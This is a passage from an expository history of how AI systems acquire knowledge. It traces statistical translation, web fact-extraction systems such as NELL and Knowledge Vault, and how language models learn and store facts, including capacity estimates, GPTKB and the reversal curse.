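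All four methods were still improving at a billion words. The differences between them were mostly smaller than the gain from adding text, and some that did poorly with little text did well with more. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between inventing algorithms and collecting data. They also acknowledged that most problems don't come with labeled examples, and tried ways to reduce the number that people would have to label.

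In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants and colleagues (2007) at Google counted sequences of up to five words in as many as two trillion words of text, for use as the P(E) of a system that translated Arabic into English. They also tried a very crude method, which they named Stupid Backoff, for scoring sequences that never occurred in the text. If the full sequence was missing, the program dropped the earliest word, looked up the shorter sequence and multiplied its score by 0.4. On small amounts of text, Stupid Backoff did worse than the best standard method, but the gap nearly closed as the text grew, and the standard method required too much computation to run on the largest collections.

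Translation quality kept rising as systems learned from more text. On BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely the output matches human translations, doubling the text added roughly half a point with news and similar sources, and about 0.15 of a point with general web pages. At half a point per doubling, gaining five points takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much text. Learning from data meant that people no longer had to enter the knowledge by hand, but each additional sentence improved translation less than the one before. Even exponential growth in the supply of text would therefore raise quality only at a steady rate.

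In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira of Google argued that speech recognition and translation had advanced faster than other language tasks because people routinely transcribe and translate for their own purposes. People don't mark the grammatical structure of sentences in everyday life, so experts have to be paid to produce examples of it. They advised researchers to choose tasks for which data already exist, and to prefer simple models with a lot of data to elaborate models with less. Richard Sutton made a related argument about computing power in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

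### What the critics said

Noam Chomsky had objected to statistical models of language long before they succeeded. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957) he compared two strings of words, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order. Presumably nobody had ever said either one, so he thought they would be equally remote from English in any statistical model. Yet any speaker can tell that the first is grammatical and the second is not. He concluded that whether a sentence is grammatical cannot depend on how probable it is.

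The argument works against a model that only counts sequences it has seen, but not against one that groups words by how they behave. Pereira (2000), in *Formal Grammar and Information Theory*, trained a model on newspaper text that learned to sort words into a small number of classes without grammatical labels. The model gave Chomsky's sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than the reversed version, because adjectives often come before nouns in newspapers, even if these particular ones do not.

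Chomsky's more troublesome objection was that words that depend on each other can be any distance apart. In "The dog that chased the cats was tired", the verb agrees with "dog", but a model that predicts each word from the previous two has only "the cats" as context and will favour "were". Using longer sequences helps, but a speaker can always add another clause, and the number of possible sequences grows far faster than any collection of text. Neural language models later handled such sentences much better.

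Kenneth Church helped lead the return to statistics around 1990. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), he described the field as swinging every twenty years or so between learning from data and building in theory. His generation had turned to simple counting methods because text had become plentiful and, after years of disappointment, there were easy gains to make. But he thought those gains would run out, and that students who had never learned about Chomsky's objections would be unprepared when that happened. He wanted universities to teach both traditions.

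Church expected the field to return to linguistic theory, but it moved to larger neural networks and more data. He was still right about the limits of the methods of his day. A model of three-word or five-word sequences cannot represent agreement across a long clause, however much text it is trained on.

### What people still built by hand

Speech recognisers needed a pronunciation dictionary, in which somebody had to write down that "said" consists of the sounds s, e and d, and do the same for every other word in the vocabulary. The dictionary was a knowledge base in the old sense, with at least 20,000 entries for a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Engineers also decided which properties of the sound to measure, how many states each sound should have and which states could follow which. When Lee found that Sphinx made many of its mistakes on short words such as "the" and "of", he gave those words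 their own acoustic models. A human expert had diagnosed and repaired the fault, much as PUFF's engineers had done with their system.

In translation, too, Brown and colleagues worked out by hand what their five models should take into account, such as word order and the number of words that each word produces. They noticed something missing from Model 1 and thought of a way to add it. The training procedure estimated millions of values for the models but could not design a new one. The IBM group later added hand-written routines to Candide that reduced French and English verbs to their basic forms, so that the program did not have to learn each form separately.

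The parallel texts took by far the most human work to produce. At 20 words a sentence, 1.8 million sentence pairs come to about 36 million words. At 2,500 words a day for 250 days a year, one translator would need nearly 60 years to translate them. That is well below the 2,000 person-years behind Cyc, and IBM did not have to pay for any of it. Canada's translators had already done the work so that members of parliament and the public could read the debates.

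Statistical translation programs could learn only from translations that people had already made. Canada publishes its debates in both official languages by law, and the European Union and the United Nations also translate on a large scale. For most pairs of languages, no institution translates between them on that scale, so the statistical method had almost nothing to learn from.

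## Programs that collected facts from the web

By the 2000s, web pages contained far more facts than Cyc's staff could have typed in. Most were in ordinary sentences, lists and tables, so several research groups wrote programs to find them and store them in a structured form, such as (Paris, capital of, France). In *Open Information Extraction at Web Scale*, Oren Etzioni presented this kind of program as the answer to the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. He considered Cyc, online games and volunteers as sources of knowledge, and concluded that acquisition had to be automatic.

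An extraction program relies on knowledge of how people express facts, and at first engineers coded that knowledge by hand too. *Open Information Extraction from the Web*, a survey from Etzioni's group at the University of Washington, describes early systems that used written reports to fill in forms about terrorist attacks. In their rules, a bank was a building that someone might attack. Engineers had to change the rules so that a bank was a company before such a system could handle reports about joint ventures.

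### Growing a list from a few examples

Some phrases identify members of a category in any subject. From "cities such as Boston, Los Angeles, and Seattle", an example in Downey, Etzioni and Soderland's *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction*, a reader who has never heard of the three places can tell that they are cities. The same wording can identify diseases or painters. Hearst (1992), in *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora*, identified a set of these patterns, partly to avoid the need for knowledge people had already encoded.

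In 1998 Sergey Brin, a Stanford student who co-founded Google that year, published a method that learned the patterns as well. He started with five books and their authors, and his program expanded them into a list of more than 15,000. The method is a form of bootstrapping, which runs in a cycle:

1. A person supplies a few seed facts, for example that Bolivia and Colombia are places.
2. The program finds sentences that mention the seeds and extracts the wording around them, such as "headquartered in X".
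3. It searches for other text with the same wording and records whatever fills the gap as a new fact.
4. It adds the new facts to the seeds and returns to step 2.

One system that started with the names of places in Latin America learned the patterns "headquartered in X", "to occupy X" and "shot in X". The last pattern is risky because it also matches phrases that don't name places, such as "shot in the leg".

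KnowItAll, from Etzioni's group, used general patterns like Hearst's to find its own seeds, then checked them with a search engine. The check was needed because a simple pattern could match "Garth Brooks is a country" in the sentence "Garth Brooks is a country singer" and wrongly list him as a country. KnowItAll compared how often a name appeared on the web with how often it appeared in phrases like "countries such as". As an invented example, if "China" appears on 10 million pages and "countries such as China" on 20,000, the ratio is one in 500. If "Garth Brooks" appears on a million pages and "countries such as Garth Brooks" on two, the ratio is only one in 500,000, so the program can reject him as a country.

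With KnowItAll, people no longer had to label examples, but they still had to name every relation in advance, so the program could not collect kinds of facts that nobody had thought to ask for. It also had to go through a slow bootstrapping process for each relation.

### Extraction without a list of relations

TextRunner, the same group's next system, did not need a list of relationships to look for. This approach, called open information extraction, relies on English expressing most relationships in a few grammatical forms. The group examined 500 sentences and found that nearly 95 per cent fitted one of eight general patterns.

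*TextRunner* (Yates, Banko and colleagues, 2007) explains how the program worked. A parser, which analyses the grammar of a sentence, was too slow to run on the whole web, so the researchers ran it on a sample. They then used a few hand-written tests to label the relationships in those sentences as trustworthy or untrustworthy. A faster program learned from these labels to make the same judgement using simple clues such as parts of speech. It then went through all the pages once, looking at pairs of nearby noun phrases. From "Kafka, a writer born in Prague, wrote The Metamorphosis", it could extract (Kafka, born in, Prague).

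In a test on 9 million pages, TextRunner extracted 7.8 million well-formed facts in less than 68 hours of processor time. Reviewers judged 80.4 per cent of a sample of 400 to be correct. On ten common relations, it found about as many correct facts as KnowItAll, and its error rate was 12 per cent, compared with KnowItAll's 18 per cent. A later run on 120 million pages produced over 500 million facts, of which more than 75 per cent were correct. In *Extracting Meaning from Millions of Pages*, Talbot (2009) quotes Google's Peter Norvig praising TextRunner for having no human in the loop.

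People still had to improve TextRunner, though. Fader, Soderland and Etzioni (2011), in *Identifying Relations for Open Information Extraction*, found two common faults in its output. From "Faust made a deal with the devil", systems of this kind extracted (Faust, made, a deal), which leaves out who the deal was with. About 7 per cent of TextRunner's extractions had this fault. In another 13 per cent the relation was meaningless, like "was central torpedo", from a sentence about a torpedo scandal.

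Their own system, ReVerb, dealt with both faults by requiring the words expressing a relation to be an unbroken phrase that started with a verb and, if longer than one word, ended with a preposition or similar word. It also required the phrase to occur with at least 20 different pairs of things in 500 million sentences. This excluded phrases such as "is offering only modest greenhouse gas reduction targets at", which fit the grammatical pattern but are too specific to be useful.

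More than 30 per cent of ReVerb's extractions were at a precision of 80 per cent or higher, compared with virtually none of TextRunner's. TextRunner did much worse than in the 2007 test, perhaps because the judges were stricter and rejected extractions such as (Faust, made, a deal), which is useless rather than false. Fader and colleagues argued that TextRunner could not have learned the two rules, because it had no information about whether a phrase was unbroken or how many pairs it occurred with. People had to read the output, work out what was wrong and write the rules themselves.

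### A program that trained on its own facts

Unlike TextRunner, which read each page only once, NELL (the Never-Ending Language Learner) used the facts it found to improve its reading. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon started it in January 2010 and ran it day and night. Every day it was supposed to extract more facts from the web and learn to read better than the day before.

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe the first version. People gave it 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which sport a team plays. Each came with 10 to 15 examples, or roughly 2,000 in all. NELL also had 500 million web pages and four components that proposed new facts:

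- A pattern learner found useful wording, such as "mayor of X".
- A list reader looked for web lists and tables that contained known examples, and took the other entries.
- A name classifier judged phrases by their form. It learned, for instance, that a name ending in "peak" is probably a mountain.
- A rule learner looked for regularities in the facts NELL already had. One of its rules was that an athlete who plays for a team plays in that team's league.

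NELL's pattern learner gave each candidate fact a probability of 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of patterns that had found it. Three patterns gave a probability of 0.875, and four gave 0.94. NELL accepted a candidate as a belief if a single component gave it a probability above 0.9, so four patterns were enough. It also accepted less certain candidates if several components had proposed them.

NELL's components checked one another, which works well if they make different mistakes. If two components each accept 10 per cent of false candidates, and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of false candidates will be accepted by both. NELL also had constraints on which beliefs could go together. Nothing could be both a beverage and an emotion, so each known beverage served as an example of a non-emotion. A fact about which city a zoo is in had to involve a zoo and a city.

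After 67 days NELL had 242,453 beliefs. Carlson and colleagues estimated its precision by checking 100 beliefs from each third of the run. The last column multiplies their estimates by the number of beliefs:

| Rounds of learning | Beliefs accepted | Estimated precision | Correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 80,000 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 55,000 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 43,000 |

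NELL accepted new beliefs at a fairly steady rate, but the number of correct ones fell by almost half.

### Semantic drift

Carlson and colleagues traced one of the errors. NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. Its pattern learner found "cookies are enabled in" on pages about web browsers and began to use "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods. It then proposed "persistent cookies", a kind of file that websites store on a computer, as a baked good. The name classifier gave the same label because it had learned to classify phrases ending in "cookies" as baked goods, and NELL accepted the classification.

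Semantic drift occurs when a bootstrapping program's mistakes lead it away from the meaning it started with. A false fact produces a bad pattern, which finds more false facts. Suppose that each round relies only on facts from the previous one, that 90 per cent of what the program derives from correct facts is correct, and that false facts lead only to other false facts. After ten rounds, the share of correct facts among the newest is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If the program were right 99 per cent of the time when working from correct facts, the share would be about 90 per cent.

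NELL's precision fell from 90 to 57 per cent, or about 1 per cent per round. This was much slower than the decline in the first example, which suggests that the constraints helped, though NELL's continued use of its original examples may also have helped. Drift caused only part of the decline. The easiest facts to extract came first, so later rounds would have needed better readers to maintain the same precision.

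The group had planned for someone to spend 10 to 15 minutes a day keeping NELL on track. In the 67-day run, people only checked the rules that the rule learner proposed, and approved 92 per cent of them. Corrections became more important later. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) reports 85,088 corrections over 58 months, or about 50 a day, almost all of which marked a belief as wrong. Members of the project made most of the early corrections, and visitors to NELL's website made many of the later ones.

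Mitchell and colleagues tested whether NELL was learning to read better by recreating it as it had been at ten points in its history and running every version on the same web pages. They checked the most confident new predictions for 31 categories and relations. Precision on the top ten for each rose gradually, to 85 per cent by November 2014. This rise is compatible with the earlier decline, since it covers only the most confident predictions, and NELL had by then gained new components and thousands of corrections. One early version also did unusually well, but the improvement was temporary. That version dated from just after a burst in which NELL received 31 per cent of all its corrections.

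Even so, some errors persisted for years. NELL correctly identified many positions on sports teams, such as quarterback, but it also labeled phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as sports positions with high confidence. It had no easy way to detect that most of these labels were wrong.

### Knowledge Vault

*From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, 2014) reports that Google's Knowledge Graph, the store of facts behind the information panels in its search results, required 99 per cent accuracy. Web extraction was far less accurate, so Google's researchers built a system that estimated how likely each extracted fact was to be true.

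*Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) combined four extractors, one for each of ordinary text, the layout of web pages, tables, and labels that website owners had added for search engines. It also used Freebase, a large public knowledge base that people had compiled, to estimate how plausible a fact was before looking at any web page. If an extractor reported that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, perhaps because it had confused him with his father or read a page that was wrong, the fact that he had been president of the United States would count against the report. Dong and colleagues compared this to the use of a language model in speech recognition.

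The examples of true and false facts used to train the system also came from Freebase. An extracted fact counted as true if Freebase contained it. An extracted birthplace counted as false if Freebase gave a different one for the same person. If Freebase gave no birthplace, as was the case for 71 per cent of the people in it, the example was left out. When Freebase has only part of a list, such as one of someone's two children, the method wrongly counts the missing child as an error.

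Knowledge Vault collected 1.6 billion candidate facts. The extractors alone gave about 100 million of them a probability of at least 0.9, and adding the knowledge from Freebase raised that number to 271 million. About 90 million of those, a third, were not already in Freebase. The probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the facts with a probability of 0.9 were true.

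Knowledge Vault was far larger than earlier collections made by extraction alone, but smaller than the Knowledge Graph, which relied on human curation and structured sources and which Dong and colleagues put at 18 billion facts. Knowledge Vault also depended on human curation through Freebase, which supplied its 4,469 types of relation, the basis for estimating whether a fact was plausible, and the examples used to learn how reliable each extractor was.

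### Why reading did not accelerate

NELL comes closest of these systems to the learner that Lenat and Feigenbaum envisioned for their second stage, in which a machine learns mainly by reading. It started with about 2,000 examples instead of a million frames of common sense, which suggests that a program can begin to read, at least in a shallow way, with very little knowledge. But Lenat and Feigenbaum also expected learning to speed up as knowledge accumulated, and NELL's did not.

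In its first 67 days NELL accepted about 110,000 beliefs a month. By November 2014 it had 2 million that met a similar standard of confidence, an average of 34,000 a month since it started. A later version of *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reported 3.81 million in July 2017, an average gain of about 57,000 a month since November 2014. This partial recovery is hard to credit to NELL's own learning, because its builders had meanwhile added a component based on neural networks and more than doubled its collection of web pages.

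NELL's self-learning rate, r in the crossover model, fell sharply, which supports the sceptic's view. During its first 67 days, NELL added beliefs each month equal to about 90% of the average number it held in that period. Between 2014 and 2017, the monthly figure was about 2%.

Mitchell and colleagues thought some slowing was inherent in the task. NELL relied on repetition, so it found the most frequently mentioned facts first. The emotions it found early included "gladness" and "loneliness", while later ones included "cavilingness" and "incredible lightness". Some categories also ran out of new members. NELL found most of the world's countries in its first few hundred rounds, but kept searching because it had no way to detect that a category was complete. It also kept searching for planets, and proposed an asteroid as one.

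NELL's fixed list of categories and relations made this worse, because NELL could fill in the list but not easily extend it. A person filtered its suggestions for new relations, leaving 62, such as which drink goes with which baked food. A related program later proposed 86,000 more, too many for NELL's hardware and software to handle. Someone still had to decide which were worth learning, and the group considered asking NELL's Twitter followers which ones were interesting. Removing the list is not enough to make learning accelerate, since TextRunner could record any relation but did not build on what it had read.

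A more fundamental problem may have been NELL's shallow analysis of each sentence. A person can learn an obscure fact by reading it once, but NELL needed to find it in several places, and a rare fact may appear in only one. NELL also could not represent time or space, and some of its methods, such as the procedure for finding noun phrases, were fixed. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to add ways of analysing single sentences in depth, and found that the neural component improved extraction. But they changed several parts of NELL over the years without testing how each change affected its growth, so it is hard to say which limit mattered most.

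NELL also could not check its beliefs against anything except more text and occasional human corrections. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that a system like this can detect whether its beliefs are consistent, but not whether they are correct. Under some conditions, though, agreement does reveal accuracy. Suppose several classifiers judge whether phrases are names of cities, and their errors are independent. Two classifiers with accuracies p and q agree with probability

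a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which can be rearranged as

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Three classifiers form three pairs, and each pair's rate of agreement gives one equation, so the three unknown accuracies can be calculated without anyone labelling phrases. For example, if the pairs agree on 74, 66 and 62 per cent of phrases, and all three classifiers are better than chance, their accuracies must be 90, 80 and 70 per cent.

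The calculation overestimates accuracy if the classifiers make the same mistakes, as NELL's did with "persistent cookies", because they then agree more often. The group developed a version that allowed for some shared errors. On 15 of NELL's categories, its estimates were within one percentage point of the true accuracy on average. By 2018 the group had not yet built this version into NELL, and it would have shown only how often a component was wrong, not which beliefs to remove.

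## How self-supervised learning takes in knowledge without an encoder

NELL searched text for facts and stored each one as a separate entry, whereas a language model keeps no such entries. The model is trained only to predict text, and it learns facts in the process because many words are hard to predict without them. Its builders therefore don't need a list of relations or any patterns for extracting facts.

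### From raw text to changed weights

The first step cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. The network turns each number into a longer list of numbers, and its layers mix in information from the earlier tokens. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, s. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

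p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

The loss for each prediction is again L = −log p, with p the probability of the true next token.

Some words are easy to predict only for a reader who knows a particular fact. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues gave the words "Adolphe Adam died in" to BERT, a Google model from 2018 that had learned by filling in missing words. Adam was a French composer who died in Paris. BERT gave "Paris" a probability of about 0.61, for a loss of 0.5, and "London" about 0.03. A model that had learned only that a city should come next might have given "Paris" 0.03 as well, for a loss of 3.5.

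Training reduces the loss by changing the weights. When a token's score rises slightly, the loss changes at a rate of p − 1 if the token is the right one and p if it is wrong. At a probability of 0.03, training therefore pushes the score for "Paris" up with a strength of 0.97. At 0.61 the strength is 0.39, and at 0.99 there is hardly any push left. Each wrong token goes down in proportion to the probability it had. The procedure then works back through the layers, calculates how the loss depends on each weight w, and makes a small adjustment:

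new w = w − η × (slope of L with respect to w)

Here η is a small number that the developers choose. One step barely changes what the model predicts about Adam, but developers repeat the step over an enormous amount of text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite a 2024 model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text.

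### Grammar, facts and skills together

The same loss function applies whatever kind of knowledge a prediction needs. To continue "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to make the verb agree with "keys", not "cabinet". "The capital of Peru is" requires a fact, and "17 + 25 =" requires arithmetic. Training strengthens anything that makes the next token easier to predict, because it lowers the loss.

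Limited storage favours learning general rules over memorising particular passages. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store at most about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, the models memorised passages until they reached this limit. With more text, they memorised less about particular passages and learned more general patterns. If the same limit holds for the 8-billion-weight model, it can store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens it trained on, so it has to compress the text.

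In Yudkowsky's story, engineers typed sums into their calculators one by one. A network too small to store a table of sums can instead lower its loss by learning how to carry. Nobody has to know the procedure in advance if the text contains enough examples of it.

A network trained this way only continues text, so a user gets at its knowledge by writing something that the right answer would naturally continue. To translate "water" into French, for example, the user can write "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, water:" and let the model continue. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, made this technique famous in 2020. It answered 64 per cent of TriviaQA quiz questions when the prompt contained only the question, and 71 per cent, with the same weights, when the prompt also contained solved examples. Developers later trained models on instructions and example answers so that users could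 ask for what they wanted directly.

Also in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas for how the loss falls as models grow. With enough text, the loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, so ten times as many weights cut the loss by about 16 per cent. In 2022 a DeepMind group found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used, and that about 20 tokens per weight made the best use of a given amount of computing. Companies could now estimate the gain from a bigger training run before paying for it, which no one could have done for another year of interviews with experts.

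GPT-3 and these formulas are now dated. The 8-billion-weight model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight because developers came to prefer small models that are cheap to run. Large models have grown too. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models, and the largest with published weights had 1.6 trillion weights, nine times as many as GPT-3.

### Pictures and programs

Image recognition once depended on people to label pictures. The standard dataset, ImageNet, had about 1.28 million training pictures in a thousand categories, and paid workers had checked the labels. A classifier trained on it could only choose among those categories, much as NELL could only fill in the relations on its list.

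OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million pictures that already had captions or other text beside them on the web. One network turned each picture into a list of numbers, another did the same for each caption, and training made the two lists similar when the picture and caption belonged together. Suppose a batch contains pictures of a dog, a kettle and a bridge, and the dog picture has similarity scores of 3, 1 and 0 with the three captions. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss for the dog picture is −log 0.84, or 0.17. The same calculation is repeated for each caption, comparing it with all three pictures. The real batches had over 32,000 pairs, so matching a picture to its caption required fairly detailed information about what the picture showed.

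To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the model picks the caption that best matches the picture. CLIP classified 76 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly without training on any of ImageNet's labelled examples, about the same as a well-known classifier trained on all of them. It was also much more accurate on unfamiliar styles, scoring 60 per cent on sketches of the same objects, against 25 per cent for an ImageNet classifier that had equalled it on photographs. But it classified only 88 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple program trained for the purpose, probably because few web pages show a handwritten digit with a caption naming it.

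Program code needed even less adaptation, because code is text. OpenAI made Codex (2021) by training a GPT model further on 159 gigabytes of Python from public repositories. On 164 short programming problems, each with tests to check the answer, Codex solved 29 per cent at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex wrote at least one program that passed the tests for 70 per cent of the problems. It learned how English descriptions correspond to programs from code that programmers had commented for one another, without any hand-written rules for the correspondence.

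By 2026 the leading models handled text, pictures and code together, and the agents described by the AI Security Institute wrote research code and ran the experiments. The models had also learned more facts. Li regularly asks new models about Hackergame, a computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from a single year, and by April 2026 several models could list challenges from several years.

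### Testing a model for facts

Petroni and colleagues designed LAMA, the first widely used test of a model's stored facts. They took facts from existing collections, turned each into a sentence with a missing word, and checked whether the model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. They gave BERT no training examples for this task.

On 41 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, the larger version of BERT was right 32 per cent of the time on average. A conventional extraction program scored 34 per cent, but the researchers had given it sentences known to contain the facts and generous help with matching names. BERT's result impressed many researchers, although a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22 per cent. BERT did best on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, where it got 75 per cent right,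 compared with 1.4 per cent for birth dates.

LAMA can underestimate a model, because a model that fails on one wording may succeed on another. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Obama is a … by profession", which is less clear than "Obama worked as a …". The scoring can also penalise good answers. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points out that birds have both legs and eyes, but the test tends to overlook such alternatives. LAMA can also overestimate a model, because a model can guess that someone with an Italian name was born in Italy without knowing anything about the person. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together, without understanding the sentences.

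Another approach is to measure how much a network can hold. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Specifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun bring the total to about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. With enough training, the networks stored about 2 bits per weight, so one biography takes up roughly 24 weights. The number of bits per weight was nearly the same for networks of different sizes and shapes.

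Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits is higher, probably because they counted everything that helped to reproduce a random string, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts. By either measure, capacity did not limit Cyc's successors. If each of Cyc's 30 million assertions needed 100 bits, a network with 1.5 billion weights could hold them all at 2 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li also calculated that 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. That comparison is shakier because it assumes, without measurement, that these sources contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

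### Writing the facts back out

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) turned a language model's knowledge into the kind of knowledge base that Cyc's staff built by hand. Their program first asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush in the form of subject, relation and object. One of the objects was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the program asked about that next, and did the same for each new name. After 27 hours, the resulting knowledge base, GPTKB, contained 101 million facts about 2.9 million things.

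*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with a stronger model. A third version, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), also distinguished things that share a name, such as Munich the city and *Munich* the film, and merged different names for the same thing. This step reduced the number of eurozone members in the model's output from 365 to 30, still more than the true figure of 21.

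| | Model | Facts | Judged true | Judged false | Cost of queries | Cost per true fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 31% | 7% | $3,500 | $0.0001 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 75.5% | 19.5% | $14,136 | $0.0002 |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 94.5% | 2% | $6,992 | $0.0002 |

Most of the remaining facts in the first version were plausible, but the judging program could not confirm them from web search results. The 94.5 per cent for GPTKB 2.0 comes from people who checked 200 facts and could read a description of each subject. An automatic judge gave a similar figure, 92.8 per cent. A companion paper, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski's *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), reports that the automatic judge's figure fell to 80 per cent without the descriptions. Some of that fall is due to ambiguity, since a fact about the film *Munich* looks false when judged as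 a fact about the city.

Cyc cost about $6.70 per assertion, some 35,000 times as much as a true fact in GPTKB 2.0. But the $6,992 covered only extracting the facts from the model. A hypothetical training cost of $100 million would add about $2.75 to each of the 36 million true facts, within the range of $2 to $6 that the group quotes for knowledge bases made by hand. The same training also produced a system that can write, translate and program, and GPTKB 2.0 recovered only some of its facts. Cyc's assertions included general rules that support long arguments, while GPTKB holds mostly simple statements. The large saving is in human encoding work, and the total cost per fact depends on how much of the training cost is assigned to the facts.

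### What people no longer do

Developers pretrain a language model on a textbook's text as it stands, without interviewing the author, translating the text into logic or having people label it. Cyc's staff, by contrast, had to choose among six meanings of "Grebes have small wings" before they could enter the sentence.

Neat lists of facts may even be a poor way to teach a network. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) invented events and trained models on either structured outlines of the facts or news articles, blog posts and other documents based on those outlines. The models trained on the outlines improved least at answering questions, although the outlines stated the facts most directly. Varied documents present the same fact in many contexts, which probably makes it easier for a model to use the fact in a new one.

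People still write the text and choose what goes into the training set, and that choice can greatly affect how much a network learns. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk, their networks stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk, if each useful fact appeared 100 times. Marking the useful documents with the name of their source raised that to half. Engineers also decide how to split up the text, how to arrange the network's layers and how large each adjustment should be during training.

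For pretraining, the sceptic's second premise holds only in a weaker form, that someone must have put the knowledge into text, pictures or code for some purpose. How fast people can type therefore no longer limits the machine, as Bostrom foresaw. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) lists reliance on a finite body of human data among the ways people still limit what these systems can do.

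### Rare facts and repeated exposure

Models learn a fact much better if it appears often in their training data. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each quiz question. A model with 176 billion weights answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and over 55 per cent when there were 10,000. They also found evidence that the number of documents caused the difference in accuracy. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the models of the time would have had to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on them.

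Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, found the same pattern in models with up to a billion weights that they trained only on Wikipedia. The models answered 66 per cent of questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4 per cent of all questions. They also learned facts better when the text named people and things than when it used expressions such as "the team". NELL had also found the most frequently mentioned facts first, for a similar reason.

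Li's results suggest that better training methods have done little to help models recall rare facts. He put 1,400 questions of varying obscurity to models of known size, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of weights, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of correct answers. At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones, even though small models have quickly caught up with older large ones at reasoning. Li argues that a skill can be compressed into a better procedure, while a fact such as the year a university was founded has to be stored. He dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes the relation with size look tidier than it is.

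Networks also need many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored 2 bits per weight only after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and half as much after 100. Exposures work better when they come from different documents. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models are more likely to reproduce a passage word for word the more often it is repeated in the training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the conditions that produce this copying may differ from those that help a model use a fact. A company that wants a model to learn a manual that exists in one copy has neither repetition nor variety. Yang lists this inefficiency as another limit on current systems, and his remedy is to have a model rewrite the small text in many ways.

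Developers can get around the problem more cheaply by connecting models to a search engine or a collection of documents, because a model can use a fact it has encountered only once if the fact is in its prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that this made answers depend less on how often a fact had appeared in training. As in an expert system, the knowledge is stored outside the reasoning program, but the store holds ordinary documents that nobody has to encode.

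### One-way facts and false ones

A model that has learned that A is B may not be able to say what B is. Lukas Berglund and colleagues demonstrated this problem, known as the reversal curse, in 2023. GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when they asked who her son was, it usually failed. This may be because training a model to predict "Pfeiffer" after a sentence about Cruise raises the probability of her name given his, but not of his name given hers.

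GPTKB shows how widespread such gaps are. Of the 318,000 marriages in the first version, only 8,000 appeared under both partners, and of 61,000 statements that one company owned another, only 6,000 had a matching entry for the subsidiary. In the version made from GPT-4.1, most marriages still appeared under only one partner. These counts exaggerate the problem, because the prompts requested general facts about each person and never specifically the name of a spouse. Still, Cyc could have filled every gap in the marriages with the single rule that if A is married to B, then B is married to A.

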